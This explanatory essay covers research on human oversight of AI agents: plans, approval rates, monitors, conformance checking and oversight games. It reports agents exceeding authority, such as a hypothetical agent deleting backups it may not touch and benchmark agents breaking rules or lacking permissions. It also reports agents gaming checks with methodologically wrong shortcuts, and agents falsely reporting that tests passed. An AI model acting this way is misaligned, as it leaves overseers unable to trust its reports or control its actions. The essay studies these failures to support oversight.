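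Co-planning was often a long exchange. One developer wrote a specification, had an agent research the problem, and questioned it until he thought it had enough context. Another agent then turned the result into instructions for a coding agent. Other developers asked the agent to justify its choices, such as using two classes (units of code) where one might do. When describing what he wanted didn't work, one developer wrote the central piece of code himself and gave it to the agent as an example. The shop's supervisor could likewise have written out the exact condition, "no purchase and no login since this date", or sorted ten accounts into "keep" and "delete" as examples.

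The developers also split large tasks into pieces they could test separately. One had learned from experience that an agent may decide a technical question one way and, hours later, decide it differently elsewhere in the same project. A small task gives the agent fewer such decisions to make. In the shop, the supervisor could have delegated listing the accounts and deleting them as two tasks. She would then have had the list before she delegated any deletion.

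Developers found it hard to judge how much to specify. They complained of explaining the obvious in simple tasks and leaving out something essential in complex ones. One developer described a journey from X to Y with a break at T. Given only that outline, an agent may write a program that always goes through T, although the program needs a setting for the length of the break. A human colleague would probably have asked for more detail.

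### Why they rarely watched agents work

Most of the developers never deliberately followed an agent's reasoning during a run, and those who looked at it usually skimmed. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers split up their tasks. On production software, a typical task took the agent a few dozen seconds to a minute, so it was easier to wait and check the result.

Usage records suggest that such short runs are normal. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. If an agent makes a wrong assumption in the third minute of such a long turn,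 a supervisor who waits for the result loses most of an hour, and if the agent is working in a live database, it may also damage data.

The developers also seemed to gain little from watching. One found that an agent did not get back on track when he corrected it during a run, so he had to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Another noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, agents began doing things he had not asked for.

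A supervisor who does not know how long a job should take can tell little from the length of a run. The shop's agent would have needed 24 batches for its 12,000 accounts, and 18 for the 9,000 that the supervisor wanted to delete. The supervisor would have had to expect 18 batches to recognize the extra six as a sign of a problem.

### Treating the plan as a record of the work

Dhanorkar and colleagues report that five of the 17 developers relied largely on the plan as a heuristic for judging finished work. These five assumed that the agent had done what the plan described and that a good plan meant good output. One said that he looked at the plan, objected if he disliked something in it, and did not care what the agent did in between.

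The heuristic saves a lot of reading. A plan may be half a page long, while the resulting code runs to hundreds of lines across many files. Every correction also requires another review, because the agent may have changed something else while fixing the fault. A developer who reads the plan carefully and skips the code can supervise several times as much work. If the agent follows its plans and the plans are specific, she will usually judge the work correctly.

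It fails when the agent departs from the plan, or when it follows a plan that leaves the important choice open, as the word "inactive" did in the shop. An agent that nearly always keeps to its plans also tends to make people complacent, as researchers found with earlier machines.

The developers also took shortcuts by treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimming summaries and changes for anything odd, and trusting the agent when the subject was new to them. One had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line but admitted he did not know the language well enough to judge the code. Another gave the same instruction to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed.

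These checks are less independent than they look, because they can all repeat the same misreading. Suppose the shop's supervisor approves the plan, the agent writes tests based on it, and another agent receives the same instruction. If both agents read "inactive" as "no purchase", the plan looks sensible, the tests pass and the agents agree. A test the supervisor writes herself would be more useful, such as one that fails if the agent deletes a customer who logged in last week. One of the developers thought people could stop reading an agent's code altogether, as long as they took full responsibility for the tests.

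Developers did not use the shortcuts everywhere. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes she needed only for a demonstration. It seems reasonable to match effort to the stakes, but the interviews can't show how many mistakes developers missed by using the shortcuts, because they could describe only the mistakes that somebody had found.

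### A correct result from the wrong method

Passi and Singh observed such a mistake in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing how well agents did ordinary research tasks. In the experiment behind one task, researchers had filmed fruit flies while a small light went on and off. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and with it off. By the laboratory's standards, it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group.

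The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the range that the team had defined as correct. The team had to examine the agent's method to discover that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The numbers were in range because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

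Suppose an agent is meant to report the average speed of five flies but measures only the third. If the flies move at 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 millimetres per second, the agent reports 12, which happens to be the correct average, so it passes the test. If the last fly in the next group moves at 26 instead of 16, the average is 14, but the agent still reports 12.

A supervisor could not have detected the shortcut from the goal or the final numbers. Passi and Singh attribute the failure to the execution, so someone who assumed that a sound plan had been followed would also have missed it. Requiring a table with one row per fly would have been a simple remedy, because missing or identical rows are easy to spot. In general, a supervisor could ask for evidence of any step that could be skipped without visibly changing the result.

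The lead researcher had a similar quick check for another task, in which an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the two lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot could not reveal every error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, while the lines still alternate and the program reports no error.

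The team also debated how much of the method to put in the instructions. In one small comparison, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions, but detailed ones cost more because the agent processed more text. In a test of the agent's ability, detailed instructions might also give away the solution. An ordinary supervisor doesn't have to worry about that, but she gains little by delegating if she has to write out every step.

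This team was checking agents rather than depending on them to finish a job, and it reconstructed runs that a busy scientist might have accepted. Passi and Singh describe selected cases and do not report how often such shortcuts occurred.

### Four conditions for oversight

From this fieldwork and earlier research, Passi and Singh derive four conditions for effective oversight. In the fly experiment they would mean roughly the following:

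- Knowledge: the scientist understands what the agent can and can't do, including that it may take a shortcut and still produce plausible numbers.
- Observation: she can see which flies' data went into the result, in a form she has time to interpret.
- Control: she can direct the work, for example by requiring an average for each fly or forbidding the agent to leave flies out.
- Intervention: she can stop, correct or undo the work in time, before the result reaches a publication.

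Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control, because supervisors can't make good use of a pause button if they can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that developers of the agent products they examined put most effort into intervention and sometimes control, and less into knowledge and observation. They suggest this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. They also hold the organisations that deploy agents responsible for giving supervisors enough time and authority.

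The four conditions help identify what is missing when oversight fails, but meeting the first three may not be enough. The airline crews who landed after unstabilised approaches met all three. Passi and Singh did not test whether supervisors catch more mistakes when all four are met.

### Question loops

In many of the runs described so far, one person worked with one agent. Lindley and colleagues (November 2026) studied what happens when several people share the work. Between March and June 2026, they followed four members of a small scientific team through interviews, five observed working sessions and some chat transcripts. The team kept notes, data definitions and earlier work in a shared repository that both people and agents could read. For each study, it also wrote a specification containing the research questions, constraints, terms and decisions already made.

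Before letting an agent start an analysis, the team used what it called question loops. The agent asked structured questions about the study, one at a time, and the members discussed each question and agreed on an answer. They then worked the answers into the specification and repeated the process until they had a final plan.

On one occasion, an agent's question exposed a disagreement among three colleagues, who each gave a different answer. Something similar could happen in the shop if the agent asked whether a customer who only logs in counts as active. The head of sales might say no, the support staff yes, and the accountant only if the customer has a guarantee. If the agent explained its plan only to the head of sales, it would receive a clear confirmation, and the support staff would discover the problem after the deletion.

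Of the practices in these studies, question loops come closest to the back-brief, which the plan-editing experiments did not test. In a question loop, however, the agent asks and the people have to state what they mean. Team members reported leaving the sessions with a common language and a clearer idea of where the work stood. Lindley and colleagues did not compare analyses made with and without the loops, so it is unknown whether the loops prevented errors. The agent supplied the question, but the people themselves noticed that their answers differed.

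### How agreement goes out of date

Some of what the scientific team agreed on never reached the agent. One person typed while the others talked, and the arguments that had settled a question were often left out of the prompt or the specification. Similarly, when one member handed work to another, the recipient got the code and the analysis but often not the reasons behind them. Suppose a colleague takes over the shop's query and finds that a condition about logins makes it slow. If nobody has recorded that customers log in to download receipts for their guarantees, the colleague may well remove the condition.

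Lindley and colleagues also interviewed seven members of a machine-learning research team. The team planned its work in quarters and two-week periods, and met weekly. Members sometimes thought they were pursuing the same objective but understood its priorities or criteria for success differently, and they often noticed the difference only at the next meeting. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

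The researchers' own workspace, the Assembly, gave agents access to goals, specifications and the transcripts of 186 meetings. But the agents consulted the goals and specifications first, and these often were not updated as the team's thinking changed in meetings and drafts. An agent could therefore follow a specification exactly and produce something nobody wanted any more. Storing more material did not solve this, because somebody still had to decide which material was current.

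All three cases fit the cycle Lindley and colleagues describe, in which people and agents build a shared understanding, act on it, drift apart and rebuild it. Drift can be harmless or even useful, as when two specialists develop different views of a problem. It does harm when one party's next action depends on something the other no longer believes.

Rebuilding takes time, so they propose doing it mainly at "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on a goal, plan or other record that may be out of date, and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. In the shop, one such moment is just before the first batch of deletions, especially if the supervisor approved the plan three weeks earlier. She could ask whether the goal is still current, what has changed since she approved the plan, and whether anyone now objects to it.

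These moments are hard to recognise because people whose understandings have diverged usually don't know it. Lindley and colleagues suggest three possible signs, which are easier to notice: an action is irreversible, responsibility is passing to someone else, or the work is about to proceed on one interpretation. A supervisor can use these signs without first detecting any divergence, for example by always reviewing the plan before a permanent deletion.

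The framework is still untested. Lindley and colleagues developed it partly from the three cases, so those cases can't count as evidence for it. They also used AI to help analyse the interviews.

### How often people approve, interrupt and automate

Seventeen interviews and a few teams are too small a sample to show how common any of these habits are. Agent companies can count them, but they have an interest in what the counts show. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file, and that users stop paying attention after many such requests.

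The most recent figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval.

The second figure suggests that people take plans more seriously than individual commands. That makes sense, because a plan concerns what to do, and people seem to keep that decision for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that users made, on average, about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. But users may reject a plan just because they want something added, and the second figure doesn't show whether people rejected the flawed plans. In the plan-then-execute experiment, trust in a plan was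 almost unrelated to its quality.

The Decoder, a news site, reports from the February study that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, users seem to move from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong.

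That reading is plausible, but there are less flattering ones. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study, cautions that people who always wanted the agent to have more independence may simply have taken time to change the default settings. Turns may also become longer with experience. In the later analysis of 400,000 sessions, a prompt from a task expert set off about twelve actions, compared with five for a novice. If experienced users' turns are also longer, interrupting 9% of them could mean stepping in less often per action than before.

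On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This is a little more encouraging than the earlier studies in which language models seldom asked, but it does not show that Claude Code asked the right questions.

The analysis of 400,000 sessions also provides indirect evidence about briefing. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of the other users. The comparison accounted for the type and estimated value of the work. However, a language model rated users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by how precisely they gave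 directions and what they asked the agent to verify. The result may therefore mean that good instructions help, that subject knowledge helps, or that people look more expert when a session is going well.

Meanwhile, people are approving individual actions less often. By the summer of 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, a program reviews each action, and the user hears about only some of those it blocks. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its own automated-review mode interrupt the user. As people see fewer requests, approval rates will reveal less about how carefully they check an agent's work.

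### What a planted mistake adds

A 97% approval rate is not in itself a sign of poor oversight. If a developer gets 200 requests in a day and one of them is dangerous, she should approve the other 199, or 99.5%. The log shows the same approval rate if she instead refuses a harmless command and approves the dangerous one. Researchers can't tell these cases apart unless they know which command was dangerous, and the simplest way to know is to plant a dangerous command themselves.

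Anthropic had a research company run sessions in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

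This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, though the exact numbers may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers may have been less careful than usual because their own code wasn't at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. People who click through requests quickly may also reach 50 requests sooner, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval with its own product.

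Interviews can reveal what people believe about the agent, which logs and planted mistakes don't show. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a proposal for a research workshop, gives the example of a developer who thinks that a coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore. That list only keeps files out of a project's version history, so the developer may unknowingly let the agent send passwords to an outside company. A log would show only an ordinary file access, but an interviewer could discover the mistaken belief. An experiment could then test whether a one-line warning changes what developers do.

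Sanchez and colleagues also warn that interviews, prediction tests and drawings rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare. People may describe their habits as more careful than they are. Developers who say they review plans closely may well do so, and the 39% rejection rate is consistent with that, but none of these studies tested this by planting a flawed plan in someone's real work.

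## Designs and tests for monitoring an agent against its plan

Monitoring an agent means comparing what it does with the agreed plan, so the plan has to describe results that a person or a program can check. The shop's eight steps listed little besides actions. The supervisor can make such a plan checkable by adding five entries to each step: the state she expects afterwards, the authority the agent uses, the evidence it must show, the deviation that triggers a pause, and the person who responds. The table does this for the account-removal plan and replaces "inactive" with the two conditions she had in mind.

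| Step | Expected state afterwards | Authority used | Evidence to show | Deviation that triggers a pause | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the customer table | A complete copy exists that the shop can restore | Read the table, add one backup file | Row counts of table and copy, trial restore of ten accounts | The counts differ or the restore fails | Database administrator |
| 2. List accounts with no purchase and no login for two years | A list exists and the customer table is unchanged | Read customers, orders and logins | The query, and 20 random accounts with both dates | A listed account has a purchase or login within two years | Supervisor |
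| 3. Count the accounts | A number is on record | Read the list | The count beside the supervisor's estimate of 9,000 | The count is below 8,000 or above 10,000 | Supervisor |
| 4. Take off accounts with open orders or unpaid invoices | No such account is on the list | Read orders and invoices, edit the list | Number taken off for each reason | A repeat search still finds one | Supervisor |
| 5. Take off staff accounts | No staff account is on the list | Read the staff register, edit the list | Names taken off | The register is missing or out of date | Personnel manager |
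| 6. Delete the rest in batches of 500 | The accounts in the batch are gone and all others remain | Delete accounts on the approved list, nothing else | Account numbers from the database's own log | The log shows a deletion that is not on the list | Database administrator |
| 7. Check for errors after each batch | The table has 500 fewer rows (fewer for a smaller last batch) | Read the error log and row count | Row counts before and after | An error appears, or the number of missing rows is wrong | Database administrator |
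| 8. Write a summary | The summary agrees with the database log | Read the logs, write one document | Both totals side by side | The totals differ | Supervisor |

Under this plan, the login dates in step 2 or the count in step 3 would probably have exposed the original agent's misreading. But if the supervisor had kept the word "inactive" in step 2 and made no estimate of her own, the run could have passed every check.

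The checks also need to allow for harmless differences. New customers may register while the agent is deleting, and then the row count in step 7 will not match the plan even though nothing has gone wrong. The shop could leave new accounts out of the count or run the job at night. It should also decide what the agent does if it pauses and nobody responds. For a permanent deletion, the safe default is to keep waiting.

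Authority needs its own column because an agent can reach the right result by a route it had no permission to take. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, and a check of outcomes alone would have passed all 921. But in 254 of those runs the agents broke at least one procedural rule, and in 164 they lacked a permission they needed. Claude Opus 5 reached all the required outcomes most often, but it broke a rule in 36% of the runs where it succeeded, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

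An agent's stated reasoning and summaries can differ from its actions, so monitoring needs records that the agent does not write. Steps 6 and 8 therefore rely on the database's log.

Filling in such a table could take half an hour, which is too long for a small, reversible job. For such a job, the supervisor might fill in only the rows for steps that are hard to undo, or reuse a table from an earlier run after checking that its definitions still apply.

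### Comparing the agent's log with the plan

Once a plan has this form, a program can do part of the comparison. Conformance checking compares a log of what happened with a model of what should have happened. It belongs to process mining, which studies business processes through software logs. According to *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025), the main techniques check the log against rules, replay it through the model, or align the two.

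An alignment pairs the entries in the log with the steps in the plan. *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) describes three kinds of move in an alignment. In a synchronous move, the same action appears in both the log and the plan. A log move is a logged action that is not in the plan, and a model move is a planned step that is not in the log.

Suppose the shop's agent finds the disk nearly full and deletes last month's backups to make room. It later forgets to count the accounts, and it looks for duplicate entries on its list, which nobody asked it to do. Counting all the batches as one action, the alignment looks like this:

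| Agent's log | Agreed plan | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Delete last month's backups | – | Log |
| Back up the customer table | Step 1 | Synchronous |
| List the accounts | Step 2 | Synchronous |
| – | Step 3 (count) | Model |
| Take off open orders and unpaid invoices | Step 4 | Synchronous |
| Take off staff accounts | Step 5 | Synchronous |
| Look for duplicate entries | – | Log |
| Delete the accounts | Step 6 | Synchronous |
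| Check for errors | Step 7 | Synchronous |
| Write the summary | Step 8 | Synchronous |

The agent completed seven of the eight agreed steps (88%), and seven of its nine actions (78%) were in the plan. Neither figure shows that the agent exceeded its authority when it deleted the old backups, because both would be the same if it had looked for duplicates twice instead.

Conformance checking can also combine the moves into a single fitness score. As *I Will Survive* (2022) explains, a common choice is a penalty of one for each unmatched entry and zero for each match. The shop's run then has a total penalty of 3. If none of its nine actions had matched any of the plan's eight steps, the total would have been 17. On a scale from 0 to 1, the run's fitness is therefore 1 − 3/17, or 0.82, which is high even though the run destroyed the shop's old backups.

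The shop can choose other costs. If it assigns a cost of 100 to an unauthorised action, the run's total cost is 102 out of a possible 116, and its fitness falls to 0.12. But someone then has to identify the unauthorised actions, and anyone who can do that could report them directly. It seems better to check each action against the authority column separately and never average the result with anything else.

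Requiring a log to align with a single sequence is also too strict for some work. The agent could correctly remove staff accounts from the list before or after removing accounts with open orders. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for generating compliance tests, therefore checks whether a log contains certain actions, lacks others and keeps dependent actions in order. In one of its scenarios, an employee asks for a monitor that is in stock, so any run that orders a new one breaks the rules.

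*AgentLTL* (2026) expresses such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. For the shop, one rule might be that no deletion may come before a successful trial restore. A program can then check the log without using another language model, whose output can vary between runs. *AgentLTL* also describes two runs in which an agent answered a question about some code in the same words but in one run never retrieved any of the material, a difference that could not be detected by checking the answer alone.

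Researchers have begun to apply these methods to groups of agents. *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) describes a coffee-ordering process in which one agent did not calculate the total. Another skipped its estimate of the preparation time and then remade an item, a step that was not in the specification. These findings are useful to whoever runs the process. The example shows what the method can find but does not test whether managers make better decisions with it.

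The original run, with its misreading of "inactive", would have scored 100% on both ratios.

### How well agents keep to plans and instructions

A supervisor who approves a plan usually expects the agent to follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether three fairly small language models followed their own plans. Each model wrote a plan and then carried out the task one action at a time. It could see the plan, but nothing forced it to follow it. A program checked whether the actions covered every declared step in order, allowing extra actions in between.

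Agents kept to the plan in between 12% and 68% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. They did so less often when plans were longer. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to 39% of its plans with four or five steps and only 10% of those with eight to ten. Part of this decline occurs because one missed step counts as a failure, and longer plans have more steps to miss. An agent that completes each step with probability 0.9, independently of the others, will complete a four-step plan 66% of the time and an eight-step plan 43% of the time.

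Oota and colleagues also wrote programs that imposed the plan's structure, for example by giving the model one step at a time. Success rose from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. Some of these programs let the agent try several plans and keep the best result, so better adherence may not explain the whole gain.

The agents in that study produced their own plans. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent that mostly received its plan from the researchers. The standard plan had four phases: find the faulty code, reproduce the fault with a new test, write a patch, and validate it. The study used GPT-5 mini and three other models, all older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

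Liu and colleagues score compliance in three parts:

- the share of planned phases that appear in the run;
- the share of planned phases that first appear in the right order;
- the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that appear in the plan, the run or both.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three parts (the cube root of their product), so a low value on one part pulls the whole score down. If each of the shop's steps is treated as a phase, the run with the deleted backups would score 7/8, 7/8 and 8/10, for an overall score of 0.85. The 8/10 differs from the earlier 7/9 because it counts kinds of activity and includes the planned step that the agent missed. This score also would not show which added action was dangerous.

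The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the fault. DeepSeek-V3 added almost no phases but omitted or reordered more. A monitor set up for one model may therefore check for the wrong deviations after a switch to another.

Runs that resolved the problem generally complied more closely with the standard plan. Easy problems may make both success and compliance more likely, and compliance was 13% lower on average on a harder set of problems. But the researchers also changed the plan itself, and success fell when they removed it. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved success, and a supervisor could easily try this. A poor plan was worse than none. Adding sensible-looking phases early in the work could also lower success, so filling a plan with extra steps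 purely for monitoring is risky.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested context files with four coding agents on 300 established software tasks and 138 new ones. The agents mostly followed the instructions in the files. For instance, they used a tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it did not.

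Files written by language models lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the established tasks and by 2 points on the new ones, while files written by developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant. The agents searched and tested more when they had a file, and the model-written files raised costs by 20% to 23%. A supervisor who sees in the log that her agent obeyed every instruction still knows little about whether it did the job properly.

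An instruction to use a particular tool is also easy to follow. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) summarises two studies with less reassuring results. In one, compliance with the rules in context files was 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt and 88.3% when a system called ContextCov turned them into checks outside the model. In the other, Yang, He and Zhou found that agents without a reminder opened a project's policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Some agents also reported that all tests had passed when there was no matching check. The shop should therefore use the database's permissions to block the agent from deleting backups, instead of relying on an instruction not to.

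### Inferring a misunderstanding from behaviour

Even when an agent follows every step, its choices within the steps can suggest that it has misunderstood the goal. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent has read "inactive" as "no purchase". It then writes a query that ignores the login table. She estimates that it would do this with probability 0.6 if it had misread the goal and 0.1 if it had not, since it might intend to look up the logins later. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a misreading:

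(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 24%

Later the agent describes a customer who logs in every week as dormant. If the same two probabilities apply to this action, the calculation starts from 24%:

(0.24 × 0.6) / (0.24 × 0.6 + 0.76 × 0.1) = 0.144 / 0.22 = 65%

Neither action breaks the plan, but together they make a misreading more likely than not. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

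- The agent has either this misreading or the right understanding, and its understanding does not change between the two actions.
- The starting probability of 5% is reasonable.
- The supervisor knows how likely each action is under each understanding. If a correct agent would ignore the login table with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the same holds for the other action, the results are only 10% and 17%.
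- Once the agent's understanding is fixed, the two actions are independent. If the agent merely copies its first query into another file, the copy adds no evidence and the probability stays at 24%.

*Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of reasoning to simulated surgical teams. The method estimates each member's understanding from that member's actions and reports a misalignment if the estimates differ. One scenario concerns protamine, a drug that reverses a blood thinner after heart surgery. The anaesthetist should give it gradually, but a trainee may believe the team wants a single large dose, which can cause a dangerous reaction.

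The researchers generated 300 runs, and in 155 the trainee had the wrong idea. When the surgeon asked for the drug, before the trainee could do any harm, the method identified 119 of the 155, or 77%. At that stage it relied only on how often the trainee communicated, because the researchers had made trainees with the right idea communicate more. With the complete run it was always correct, but that data included how much of the drug the trainee had given.

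The method's overall accuracy at the earlier stage was 66%, which implies false alarms for about 65 (45%) of the 145 teams that had no misalignment. Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less serious when a life is at stake. They would be a bigger problem in an office where misunderstandings are rare. If only 5% of jobs involved a misunderstanding, and the method caught 77% of these and raised false alarms in 45% of the other jobs, about one alarm in twelve would be right, and a supervisor would soon stop reading them.

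No people took part in these simulations, and the method started with a description of how a person with each understanding would behave. The shop's supervisor has no such description of her agent. She could build a rough one by running the agent many times on a test database, half the time with a deliberately wrong definition, and counting how often each suspicious action appears. She would need to repeat this after changing the model.

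*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021) tested a similar approach with human players, in teams of three on simulated rescue missions in Minecraft. Players could put numbered markers outside rooms, but one player in each team had instructions that swapped the meanings of "victim here" and "no victim here". Nobody told the players that their instructions might differ. A program used what appeared on each player's screen and where the players put markers to infer which player had the swapped meanings. It did significantly better than chance and about as well as human observers.

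The players' situation resembles the shop's, where two parties unknowingly use one word for different things. However, the program looked for one known difference between two known sets of instructions, so it could not have discovered a misunderstanding that nobody had thought of. It also looked for the beliefs of people, not of an AI agent.

Conversation can reveal other kinds of mismatch. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) distinguish four types in *Are you with me?*, which the table illustrates with the shop example.

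| Type | Meaning | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Belief contradiction | One party believes something and the other believes the opposite | The supervisor thinks customers who log in will stay, and the agent thinks they will go |
| Omission | One party lacks a belief that the other holds and that it should have | The agent does not know that some accounts carry five-year guarantees |
| False belief | A belief conflicts with an established fact | The supervisor thinks the backup is complete, but the newest accounts are missing |
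| Unsupported belief | Nothing available confirms or contradicts a belief | The agent assumes that customers who stay away for two years never return |

In one study, 20 pairs of people had to find and photograph targets in a video game. One partner had the written descriptions and the other had the better binoculars, so they had to talk. Across four eight-minute levels, a language-model system found 1,447 mismatches, between 44 and 176 per pair. Omissions were the most common, while false and unsupported beliefs were rare. Many pairs contradicted each other less as they gained experience, but omissions changed less.

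The number of mismatches in the first three levels predicted the number in the fourth (correlation 0.56), though Kowalyshyn and Scheutz caution that this may only mean that some pairs always have more mismatches than others. They check the system against performance by describing the scores of only two pairs. The task also deliberately gave the partners different information, which must have encouraged omissions. Even so, the types of mismatch suggest different remedies, since a contradiction calls for discussing a specific case and an omission calls for someone to supply the missing information. An agent's questions won't reveal everything it doesn't know, so the supervisor should also search her own knowledge for facts missing from the plan.

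### Who watches, and when

Someone still has to act on the results of all these checks. The table compares five ways to organise this and gives the most relevant evidence from people.

| Arrangement | When a person looks | Evidence with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checkpoints | At steps chosen in advance | Tested with agents: in the plan-then-execute experiment, approving every action did not improve people's trust in the results |
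| Pauses on deviation | When a check fails | Indirect: airline crews often continued landings that their rules told them to abandon |
| Learned check-ins | When the agent asks | Overman and Bayati used a language model in the person's place |
| Automated monitor | When a program reports a problem | Indirect: people using aids on earlier machines missed problems that the aid did not report |
| Separate directing and monitoring roles | Throughout the work | Indirect: observations of airline crews |

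A fixed checkpoint can catch an error even when there is no sign of trouble. Suppose that checking the list before step 6 takes five minutes and reliably catches a misreading, while restoring the wrong accounts would take ten hours. The check is worthwhile if the chance of a misreading is above 5/600, or about 0.8%, and the supervisor's starting estimate is 5%. Repeating the check before each of the 18 batches would take an hour and a half and reveal little more, because all the batches come from one list.

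Pausing on deviation takes less of her time, since she looks only when something has changed. But if the agent has to pause over every difference from the plan, she will get requests about trivial matters. A note in the log would be enough for a change in batch size, while any attempt to delete something outside the approved list should stop the work, however small it is. These pauses miss whatever the plan doesn't define, so a checkpoint is still needed before irreversible work.

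In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) propose that agents learn when to ask. At each step, the agent proposes an action and chooses whether to "play" (carry it out) or "ask", while the overseer simultaneously chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The overseer can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the overseer chooses to oversee. If the agent plays, the action goes ahead whatever the overseer chose.

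The agent and supervisor learn from a shared reward. In a simple grid world, entering a dangerous square subtracts 50 points, while asking and overseeing subtract 0.1 each. If oversight removes the danger, asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of harm is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. If the designer sets a larger combined penalty for asking and overseeing, say 5 points, the threshold rises to 10%. The designer's estimate of how much an interruption burdens the supervisor therefore largely determines how often the agent asks.

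Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the rewards and the penalty for asking, if an agent benefits from switching from asking to acting alone, the switch cannot harm the person. They leave it to the designer to meet these conditions, so the proof does not automatically apply to existing agents. They also tested the idea on 144 tool-use scenarios, such as a trade request that omits the amount. In the test scenarios, the trained agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones.

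This selectivity is impressive, but the "human" was another language model, which had trained alongside the agent and oversaw 99.8% of the risky points. The researchers had also identified the risky points in advance, and oversight always made them safe. A human supervisor may be in a meeting, tire of being asked, or approve a mistake. The lack of an override is another reason for caution, because if the shop's agent were confident in its misreading and did not ask, the supervisor could not stop it.

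Asking can also teach the agent about the person. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) presents a related mathematical model in which the person and the agent each have private information. The agent learns about the person's information mainly from her corrections, which it sees only after asking. An agent that asks less because things seem to be going well therefore has fewer chances to discover that it has misunderstood her.

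An automated monitor can follow every action without the fatigue a person would feel. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds one by turning records of successful runs into a map of which action usually follows which. The monitor uses this map to predict failures and stop runs early. This method needs no written plan, but it compares the agent with its own past runs. If the shop's earlier jobs all used the wrong definition of "inactive", a run that repeated the mistake would look normal.

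A monitor's report to a person should help her decide quickly. For the deleted backups, it might read: "Before step 1, the agent deleted four backup files. The plan only allows it to add one. Work has stopped, and you can recover the files until midnight." A risk score of 0.82 would be much less useful. Supervisors can still become complacent when alarms are rare, so the shop could occasionally plant a harmless deviation to test both the monitor and the supervisor.

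One person could direct the agent while another monitors it, much as the monitoring pilot does on a flight. This has some appeal because people monitor machines better when they have no other task. The second person also brings another understanding of the goal. A colleague from customer support, for example, might notice at once that the list contains people who still download receipts.

That benefit disappears if the monitor learns the goal only from the approved plan. In the shop, the colleague should write down which kinds of customer to keep before she reads the plan. She also needs the authority to stop the work without first persuading the supervisor. A second AI agent could do her job more cheaply, but it may share the first agent's misreading.

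### When the plan or the supervisor changes

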